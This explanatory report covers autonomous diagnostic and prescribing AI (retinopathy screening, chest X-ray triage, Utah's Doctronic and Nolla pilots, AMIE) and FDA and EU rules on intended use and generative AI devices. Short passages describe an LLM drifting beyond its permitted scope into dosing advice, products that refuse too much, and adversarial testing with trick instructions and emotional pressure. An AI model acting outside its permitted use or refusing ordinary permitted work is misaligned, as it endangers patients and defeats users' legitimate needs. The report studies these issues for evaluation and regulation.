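Breast screening programmes have since used AI scores on women attending appointments, as in the MASAI trial, where the score determined whether one radiologist or two read an examination. In Germany, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women in the national programme. The software labelled examinations as normal when its confidence was high and left unclear ones unlabelled. It also alerted radiologists who were about to clear an examination that it rated as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. The study is good evidence that such labels can help radiologists, but it was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the software. They also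 remained responsible for the examinations labelled normal, so the study did not test what happens when nobody reads them.

### When is it worth skipping the human reading?

The right threshold depends on what a human reading costs and what it would achieve. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, c the cost of a human reading, L the loss from missing the disease, and m the share of diseased patients whom the human also misses. If the AI clears the patient, the expected loss is pL. If a human reads the case, the hospital pays c and still has an expected loss of pmL. Leaving false alarms aside, the AI should clear the patient when

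$$pL < c + pmL, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{c}{L(1-m)}$$

Suppose a reading costs 1 unit, a missed disease costs 1,000 and the human misses 20% of cases. The threshold is then 1/(1,000 × 0.8), or 1 in 800. If one of 800 patients has the disease, reading all their scans costs 800 units. The human has an 80% chance of finding the sick patient, which prevents an expected loss of 800 units, so the hospital breaks even.

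m should be estimated from cases the AI scores low, since radiologists may miss more of the disease in these than in others. If m is 60% instead of 20%, the threshold rises to 1 in 400. False alarms also raise the threshold. If a radiologist wrongly recalls 3% of healthy patients and each recall costs 10 units, the total cost of a reading is about 1.3 units, and with m at 20% the threshold becomes roughly 1 in 615.

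L, the loss assigned to a missed cancer, is much harder to set than the other quantities because the hospital, its patients and whoever pays for the readings may disagree about how large it should be.

### How a badly calibrated score breaks the rule

The rule works only if the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that among patients it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of disease, about 1 in 1,000 have it.

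A developer might calibrate the software where 1% of patients have the disease, and a hospital might then use it in a clinic where 5% do. If the disease looks the same in both places, each patient's true odds are about five times what the software reports. A patient with a reported risk of 1 in 1,000 has a true risk of about 1 in 190. The software will clear her, although her true risk is far above the limit of 1 in 800.

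Among 10,000 such patients, about 52 have the disease, but the software's probabilities imply only 10. Reading all their scans would cost 10,000 units and find about 42 of the 52 cases, preventing a loss of 42,000. Based on the software's probabilities, the readings would prevent a loss of only 8,000, less than their cost, and so wouldn't be worth doing. The area under the curve, the usual measure of accuracy, would not reveal the problem, because the software may rank patients just as well in the new clinic as in the old one.

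A hospital can test locally how often the AI clears patients who are ill, but it needs a lot of patients. If none of n cleared patients turns out to be ill, the true rate of disease among cleared patients could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 800, a hospital would need about 2,400 cleared patients with no misses. Few clinics have that many cases with a reliable final diagnosis.

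### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Patients often have no symptoms until late, so they need regular eye examinations, but many never get them.

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician making the decision. A staff member with minimal training photographs both eyes in a primary care clinic. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends that the patient see an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another screening in 12 months. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. These figures come from a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues at ten American primary care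 sites, which compared the software's results for 819 people with expert grading of more detailed images.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild retinopathy. The software refers 87 of these 100 and clears 13. It also refers 84 of the other 900. Of the 829 patients it clears, about 1 in 64 is a missed case, much higher than the 1 in 800 in the earlier example. But retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and the patient should be back within a year, so the harm from a miss is far less than 1,000 times the cost of an examination. If a specialist would miss 10% of cases, then under the rule the software should clear these patients as long as the harm from a miss is less than about 70 times the cost of a specialist's examination.

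The FDA limited the device to adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It advised against use in pregnant patients, people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and people with a history of laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. Someone in these groups may have a different eye disease, or one that changes too fast for a yearly check.

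The software also checks the quality of the photographs. If they are too poor, the staff retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary, and refer the patient to a specialist if this fails. In the trial, the software produced a result for 96% of eligible participants. The remaining 4% may include people with cataracts or other eye problems, which can cause poor images.

The best argument for this use is that more patients get examined. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had had an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Screening everyone with a test that finds 87% of cases is far better than referring them to a specialist whom about four in five never see.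 But only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist. The participants were 8 to 21 years old, younger than the people for whom the FDA had authorised the device, so the trial is better evidence about attendance than about accuracy in adults.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend much of their time on chest X-rays that turn out to be normal. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification in 2022 to report some of these without a radiologist. The software issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads the rest.

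Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals, with specialist chest radiologists deciding which were abnormal. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72% for the hospitals' original radiology reports. But it achieved this by flagging most of the normal X-rays too. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so radiologists would have had about 8% fewer X-rays to report.

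The software cleared 130 X-rays, 120 normal and 10 abnormal. Only one of the 10 showed a critical finding, a rate of 1 in 130 cleared X-rays. With a single miss, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%, so we can't tell from this study whether the software meets a limit of 1 in 800. The study also covered hospital patients, nearly three quarters of whom had an abnormal X-ray. Among healthier people, the software would probably clear a larger share, and fewer of those cleared would be ill.

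This was a retrospective study of adults standing for a front-view X-ray, so we can learn little from it about children or about X-rays taken at the bedside of very sick patients. It also couldn't measure what happens after an autonomous report, such as whether a doctor who receives an all-clear stops looking for the cause of a cough. Software that reports only normal images can err only by missing an abnormality, and people are least likely to notice that kind of error. A hospital that uses it should have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays.

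### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American start-up, has a chatbot that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. This is harder than reading an image, because the software has to find out from the patient whether anything has changed. Utah law normally requires a licensed prescriber, so the state agreed not to enforce that rule during a pilot it announced in January 2026.

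The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's AI handles prescription renewals. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks the photo against Surescripts, a prescription database, and its chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent tests and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

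The company's list of about 190 permitted drugs covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the list excludes injectables, pain management drugs and ADHD medicines.

If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over. But if the software can't read the label or match the patient's name to it, the chatbot tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. She then has to find a clinician herself, whereas IDx-DR's unreadable cases go to a specialist.

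The agreement has three phases, with less human review in each. In October 2026, Utah began a similar pilot with Nolla Health, whose app analyses photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe eight acne creams and gels for the first time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's later phases, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives Nolla's plan:

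| Phase | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each one in advance, for the first 250 patients | A doctor reviews each one in advance, for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | Doctors check 10% of cases | The AI prescribes for the next 400 patients, and a doctor reviews the prescriptions weekly |
| 3 | Doctors check random samples | A doctor checks at least 10% each month |

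(Becker's Hospital Review gives Doctronic's first limit as 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, which would take much longer to reach.)

### What Doctronic's results show

In May 2026, Doctronic published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI did not recommend renewal, the doctor agreed 69% of the time and thought it was too cautious the other 31%.

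For every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about 72 prescriptions on its own. In six or seven of these, the first doctor wanted to know more, and in about two, neither doctor was satisfied. The AI would also have sent about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97% figure is biased upward. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second opinion could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. A fairer test would also give the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they would not know about a symptom the chatbot had failed to ask about.

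Doctronic also told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The figure comes from the company's own study of a different task, so it is weak evidence about renewals.

In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

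The absence of serious incidents among a few hundred patients is weak evidence that the system is safe. If it seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no such case among the first 250. Doctors also approved each renewal during this phase, so the results reflect the combined performance of the AI and the doctors.

### The dispute with Utah's doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April urged the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, because she may need a different dose, have side effects or be taking a new drug that interacts with the old one. Without these checks, patients can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the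 pilot's five-member supervisory board included AI specialists but no doctors.

In its proposal, Doctronic disputes the board's description of ordinary care, pointing out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks about side effects every time may check more than many doctors do. The state seems to have taken this comparison seriously. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's health record, and compared the information Doctronic had with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

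Both sides could be right, since the board describes what a renewal should involve and Doctronic describes what often happens. A trial would settle the matter if it randomly assigned patients to the AI or to their usual clinic and compared side effects, missed doses and hospital visits, which are much better evidence than doctors' agreement with the AI.

The state kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list, HealthDay reports, and set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a doctor the board chose oversees reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

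### Has Doctronic's AI renewed prescriptions alone?

The Utah system began with a clinician in the loop, although early reports described it as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare found it still in the first phase about seven months after the January announcement. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommended renewal.

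The pilot's legal position in late 2026 is less clear. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing, which Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates to October 2025, so it should have expired in October 2026 unless the state extended it. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, described the pilot as still under way on 27 October, so an extension seems likely. As far as public reports show, the AI had not yet renewed prescriptions alone, and there is no evidence of how safely it would do so.

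### Reviewing the AI's work before the patient gets advice

An AI can also run a consultation while a doctor makes the final decision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested this with AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis. AMIE interviewed the patient by text but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then wrote a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a primary care doctor later reviewed and could change before the patient received them. The doctor did not have to be available during the conversation, so one doctor could in principle supervise many consultations.

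The patients were actors following scripts. The researchers randomly assigned the consultations to AMIE, to primary care doctors, or to a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. The supervising doctors strongly preferred AMIE's consultations to those of both groups of clinicians. AMIE also accurately followed the ban on individual advice.

The comparison favoured AMIE because clinicians normally examine patients and give advice as they go along, and those in the study could do neither. The result therefore doesn't show that AMIE takes a better history than a doctor in an ordinary appointment. The supervising doctors also saw AMIE's proposed plan when they made their decision, which can cause automation bias. Because the patients were actors, the study couldn't measure harm from diagnoses that both AMIE and the supervising doctor missed.

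Researchers have since tested AMIE more cautiously, with real patients. In a 2026 feasibility study, Brodeur and colleagues had 100 adults chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment at an American academic medical centre. People watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. All the patients then saw a clinician. The study suggests that AMIE can interview patients without obvious danger when closely monitored. It did not test whether a doctor who never meets the patient can catch AMIE's mistakes.

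### Should AI decide alone?

For many patients, the alternative to an AI's decision is a long wait or no care at all. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of the state's current healthcare providers to retire by 2035. If a clinician must approve every case, clinicians' time still limits how many patients can get care. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

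Software can also apply the same rule to every patient at any hour. This advantage is greater for image-reading software whose version the developer has locked than for an LLM, which may give different answers to the same question.

Human review can also add errors, especially in the cases a deferral rule would clear. Among 10,000 patients with a true risk of 1 in 1,000, a radiologist who misses 20% of disease and wrongly recalls 3% of healthy people would find eight of the ten sick patients and send about 300 healthy ones for unnecessary tests. That may well be worthwhile for an early cancer, but it probably isn't for a mild condition that the next screening would find anyway.

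The first argument against autonomy is that some harms are too rare to appear in a pilot. If an error affects 1 renewal in 1,000 and doctors check 10% of cases, they will see on average only one of the ten errors in every 10,000 renewals. A fault in an AI that serves a whole state also affects everyone who uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only her own patients.

Deferral also offers little protection to patients who differ from those in the training data. It relies on unclear cases getting an uncertain score, but the software can give a confident but wrong score to an unfamiliar kind of patient, and then no clinician sees the case. A hospital can exclude groups for whom it has too little evidence, but this denies them the faster service, and they may include the people who already have the most trouble seeing a doctor.

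Another objection is that a clinician notices things nobody asked her to look for. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes in for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, and the clinician considers whether the drug is to blame. Doctronic's chatbot partly answers this objection by asking about new side effects, but the patient still has to recognise a symptom and report it. The problem can be worse in a hospital, where experts worry that AI could misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing that a decision was made (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

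These objections are weaker for retinopathy screening than for prescription renewals. The eye software checks a photograph for one condition, and a patient it clears should be examined again within a year. A patient on the wrong drug may be harmed within days, and if she keeps renewing through the chatbot, she may not see a clinician for a long time. Before letting Doctronic's AI act alone, Utah should at least require the company to contact patients a few weeks after a renewal and to send them back to a clinician after a fixed number of renewals.

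## How are the permitted uses of a diagnostic AI defined?

The manufacturer states what a diagnostic AI is for, the regulator decides whether the evidence supports that use, and a hospital can then set narrower limits. The manufacturer's statement, called the intended use, matters most because it determines what evidence the regulator asks for and, in the United States, can determine whether the regulator reviews the software at all. This approach suits software that does one task but fits LLMs badly, because they will attempt almost any task a user gives them.

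### The limits on one delivery-date program

Doctors usually date a pregnancy from the woman's last period or a first-trimester ultrasound scan. Some women had irregular periods and no early scan, so neither method can date their pregnancies reliably. In February 2026 the FDA authorised Delivery Date AI, a program that analyses later ultrasound images to predict the day these women will give birth. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces the FDA's order on its page *Delivery Date AI*.

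The order sets out the program's indications for use, meaning the condition and patients the FDA authorised it for. It also requires tests on the intended patients and equipment. The last column of the table is an inference from those requirements.

| Element | What the FDA authorised | A possible change | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting the actual day of delivery | Estimating how many weeks pregnant the woman is | Comparison with dates from first-trimester scans |
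| Patients | Women aged 18 or over with one fetus, between 14 weeks and 36 weeks 6 days pregnant, with no reliable due date | Women carrying twins | Results for twin pregnancies, which tend to end earlier |
| Input | Raw images from compatible ultrasound machines | A handheld scanner | Accuracy on images from that scanner |
| User | A healthcare practitioner (the device is prescription-only) | The pregnant woman herself | A study of whether women understand the date and how they act on it |
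| Setting | The clinical environment described in the labelling | A rural clinic with less experienced staff | Accuracy on images those staff take |
| Role of the output | An aid to judgement, alongside standard dating methods | The sole basis for scheduling an induction | Outcomes for mothers and babies |
| Exclusions | No assessment of preterm birth or other complications | Warning of preterm birth | The share of preterm births caught, and the false alarms |

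Predicting the day of birth and predicting preterm birth need different evidence, so software that does the first may not be used for the second. A program could be accurate to within a week for most women and still miss nearly all the preterm births, because there are few of them.

Users can also misread a correct prediction. Suppose the program correctly predicts that a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant will give birth in eight weeks, at 36 weeks. A doctor who mistakes that date for an ordinary due date, which assumes a 40-week pregnancy, will conclude that she is already 32 weeks pregnant and overestimate the fetus's maturity by four weeks. The FDA listed this confusion among the device's risks and requires the software to explain on screen what the date means.

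The manufacturer must choose a target for accuracy and justify it clinically, as the FDA's conditions do not set a maximum error in days. A hospital therefore can't tell from the authorisation alone whether the program is accurate enough for the decisions its doctors want to make.

### How the stated purpose determines the review

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through the 510(k) process, according to the Congressional Research Service. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance.

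No device on the market had the same purpose as Delivery Date AI, so it had no predicate. Its maker, Ultrasound AI, used the De Novo route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA put the program in Class II and created a category for software that predicts delivery dates. A competitor can now use the 510(k) process by showing that its product is equivalent and meets the same conditions. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to describe a product's purpose so that it matches that of an existing device.

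In European law, a device's "intended purpose" is the use its manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and advertising, and in the clinical evaluation. Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in any of these classes.

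The same algorithm can therefore fall into different classes. A program that estimates delivery dates to help a clinic plan appointments would probably face lighter review than one that tells doctors when to induce labour.

### What a clinician may do off-label

Off-label use means using an authorised device outside its stated purpose, patients or setting. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets practitioners prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to their patients for any condition. A doctor could use Delivery Date AI for a 17-year-old, although the FDA authorised it only for adults.

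The manufacturer has much less freedom and generally may not promote the program for teenagers without going back to the FDA. It must also file a new submission before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as the FDA (2025) explained in its clearance letter for UpDoc, an insulin program.

Despite the doctor's freedom, a patient who comes to harm can still sue her for malpractice, and the hospital can forbid the use. The doctor also can't rely on the evidence behind the authorisation. That may matter little for a woman a few months short of 18, but it matters a lot for a woman carrying twins, because the software might return an ordinary-looking date without warning that it was never tested on twins.

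The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers, while national law largely governs what an individual doctor may do. But an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's legal obligations. A hospital that routinely uses software for a new purpose therefore runs a larger legal risk than a doctor who does so once. The EU AI Act will also require hospitals to follow the instructions for high-risk AI systems.

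### Decision support that the FDA does not review

Some software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device in the United States. Congress made this exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart trace.
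2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a healthcare professional or gives her recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Programs that read mammograms or chest X-rays do not meet the first criterion, so they are devices no matter how fully they explain their results. Software that advises patients does not meet the third criterion.

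The fourth criterion requires human oversight. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the intended patients and the inputs, explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, and showing the clinician any missing data about her patient. Software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA also gives automation bias as a reason. Its list of devices includes software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, which seems to describe the Epic sepsis model.

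Two of the FDA's examples show how much can depend on the fourth criterion. One program gives the doctor a ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient, and the other does the same with approved treatments for depression. Both take a diagnosis and demographic details from the patient's record and search a database of clinical studies. Neither analyses an image or supports an urgent decision, so both satisfy the first three criteria.

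The chemotherapy program also gives the doctor the full reports of the studies and a summary of each one's strength. It identifies the studies that best match her patient and shows the drugs' warnings. She can check why a drug ranked first, so the program is not a device. The depression program does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so it is a device. Its developer could probably avoid FDA review by adding that information, without making the ranking any more accurate.

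The main weakness of the fourth criterion is that clinicians who can review the basis for the advice may still follow it when it is wrong. The doctors in Qazi's and Chanda's experiments had sources to check, but wrong advice still misled many of them. The FDA acknowledges that some developers may need to run usability tests. A stricter version of the criterion would require developers to plant errors and count how many the doctors catch.

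### The new exception for a single recommendation

In its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. The agency still thinks such software fails the third criterion, because a single answer can direct the doctor's judgement. But under a policy of enforcement discretion adopted in January 2026, it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy.

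The FDA pairs examples that fall under the new policy with similar software that does not:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The FDA still intends to enforce them |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
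| Recommends physiotherapy-style care or a surgeon for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings |

Under the policy, developers do not have to add poor alternatives to a list just to avoid regulation. That could also help doctors, because radiologists in Spitzer's study followed wrong advice more often when they saw a list.

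However, the exception assumes the software is right that only one option is good. A doctor who sees one antibiotic can't tell from the output whether the software ruled out the others correctly or overlooked a better one. In the Stanford consultation cases, most of the severe errors in LLM advice were omissions.

### Why LLMs resist a stated purpose

Delivery Date AI takes an ultrasound image and returns a date, so a user can't ask it whether to take a drug. An LLM accepts any question and can give different answers to the same one, so a sentence in its instructions does little to limit how it is used. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports the FDA's concern that such features make a product's intended use harder to confine.

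The use of an LLM can also change during a conversation. A patient with diabetes might ask what a blood sugar of 250 means and, after a few more questions, the LLM might recommend that she take four extra units of insulin. Its developer may have intended it only to provide information. Even if it also reminds her to talk to her doctor, she now has a dose and may take it.

The developer of a general-purpose LLM may claim no medical purpose for it. The FDA regulates medical devices rather than AI models, so the same model can be unregulated as a general assistant but part of a regulated device when another company builds it into a diagnostic product. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into the general assistant is not told which patients or tasks, if any, it has been tested for.

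### The FDA's grid of independence and harm

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the official in charge hopes to produce formal guidance eventually.

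The FDA suggests judging each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. At the low end of the first scale, software provides information without pushing the user towards an action, such as a risk score for heart disease. More independent software directs the user to do something, acts under a clinician's supervision or, at the top of the scale, acts alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples, some of which fit into a simple version of the grid:

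| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts without a clinician | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Advice about chest pain can therefore rank as high risk even though the software only produces words. The FDA would also judge the advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. The same product might rank as riskier for patients than for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency is asking similar questions about generalists and specialists.

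The grid is a sensible improvement on treating all LLM products alike, but it does little to account for how likely an error is or who would catch it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the FDA has not said what evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

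### Testing an LLM like a trainee doctor

No test can cover every question that an LLM might get. The FDA notes that medical boards also examine doctors on only a sample of what they will meet in practice. It is therefore considering what it calls a competency-based approach, in which a developer would first run a large set of non-clinical tests and then check the results in more realistic conditions.

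Innolitics lists ten abilities that the first stage might cover, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking the right follow-up questions, calculating doses and working equally well for different groups of patients. The developer would test the finished product with its instructions and safeguards in place, since the underlying model might behave differently without them.

One of the ten is staying within scope. Testers would try to push the product outside its permitted use through trick instructions, emotional pressure or a long conversation that gradually changes the subject. The product would also fail if it refused too much, like an insulin assistant that won't discuss insulin.

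Long conversations need separate tests because small risks add up. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of straying outside the permitted use, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one such reply in a 20-reply conversation is

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 2\%$$

A clinic with 5,000 such conversations a year would have about 100 that went out of scope. A test of single questions could easily make the product look safer than this figure suggests. In practice, the replies are not independent, because a model that has gone out of scope once has that answer in its context and may be more likely to do so again.

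The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. From least to most demanding, a developer could test the product on past patients' data, run it on current patients while hiding its output from staff, have it talk to actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases, or run a prospective study. AMIE's first oversight study, which used scripted patients, resembles the test with actors. The FDA might not require a prospective study for every device.

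For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA is considering comparing the AI's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the answers of a median clinician. These standards are quite different because a panel can correct its members' individual mistakes. The FDA would also accept an LLM as the grader if it were independent of the developer and the model's maker. That would make large tests affordable, but an LLM that shares the product's mistakes will grade them as correct, so human experts should at least check a random sample of the grades.

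### Disagreements over the proposals

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging devices by independence and consequence, but asks the FDA to refine the two scales. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and hospitals, also wants the agency to clarify that software outside the legal definition of a device is exempt. Covington also considers this unsettled, because the FDA did not say which generative AI functions count as devices. For a doctor who uses an LLM, whether it counts as a device may matter more than the details of the grid.

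People also disagree about how much a developer must prove before selling a product. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at that point in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company. The firm earns money by helping companies through FDA review, so it has an interest in a cheaper route. Its argument is reasonable for low-risk advice, where a mistake does little harm before someone finds it. But if a product adjusts insulin, a fault the developer had not tested for could harm patients in the first months.

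People also disagree about whether device law suits LLMs at all. The Congressional Research Service reports that some want to regulate generative AI more like a healthcare provider, or give other agencies a role, while others think the FDA's existing powers are enough. A medical board can discipline a doctor for working outside her competence, but responsibility for an LLM has to fall on a company or a person, which limits the comparison between an LLM and a trainee doctor as a basis for regulating it like a provider.

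### Did the FDA clear an LLM in UpDoc?

The sources conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026 that the agency did not appear to have done so. In its August article, Innolitics describes UpDoc as an LLM function that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

The FDA has cleared UpDoc, which its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists as a drug dose calculator in an entry dated 23 December 2025. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin and includes a conversational service called the UpDoc Agent. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms to the agent by voice or text. Neither this summary nor the company's own, which accompanies the clearance letter, mentions an LLM or generative AI.

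The LLM claim comes from UpDoc, which on 25 June 2026 announced an FDA-cleared product with LLMs that talk to patients. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), published the same day, the consultancy Innolitics was unsure whether the announcement was about the device cleared in December or a newer one. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) later linked the announcement to the December clearance.

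These records show only that the FDA cleared an insulin program with a conversational interface and that its maker says the product uses LLMs. They don't establish whether the cleared version contained an LLM or whether the FDA evaluated one, so the Congressional Research Service's cautious wording still holds. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to other generative AI products, including two that draft chest X-ray reports, but this status only helps a company through development and review and doesn't permit it to sell the product.

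UpDoc separates its conversation with the patient from the dosing decision. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for changing the dose. Ordinary software applies that rule to what the patient reports. By default, the software can't change the dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the program locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

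The conversational part can still cause harm by recording the wrong facts. If it repeatedly records a patient's blood sugar as higher than she reported, the dosing rule will raise her insulin even though the rule itself is working correctly. Three increases of 20% would raise her dose from 30 units to about 52, unless the clinician's maximum prevented it, and could happen in less than two weeks on the fastest permitted schedule. The company tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. Before adopting UpDoc, a hospital should test how accurately it records numbers from patients with different accents and from those who correct themselves mid-sentence.

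### Changing the software without changing its purpose

Developers update software far more often than manufacturers redesign scanners, and an important change normally requires a new FDA submission. Since 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a list of planned changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the original device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as each one passes the tests in the plan.

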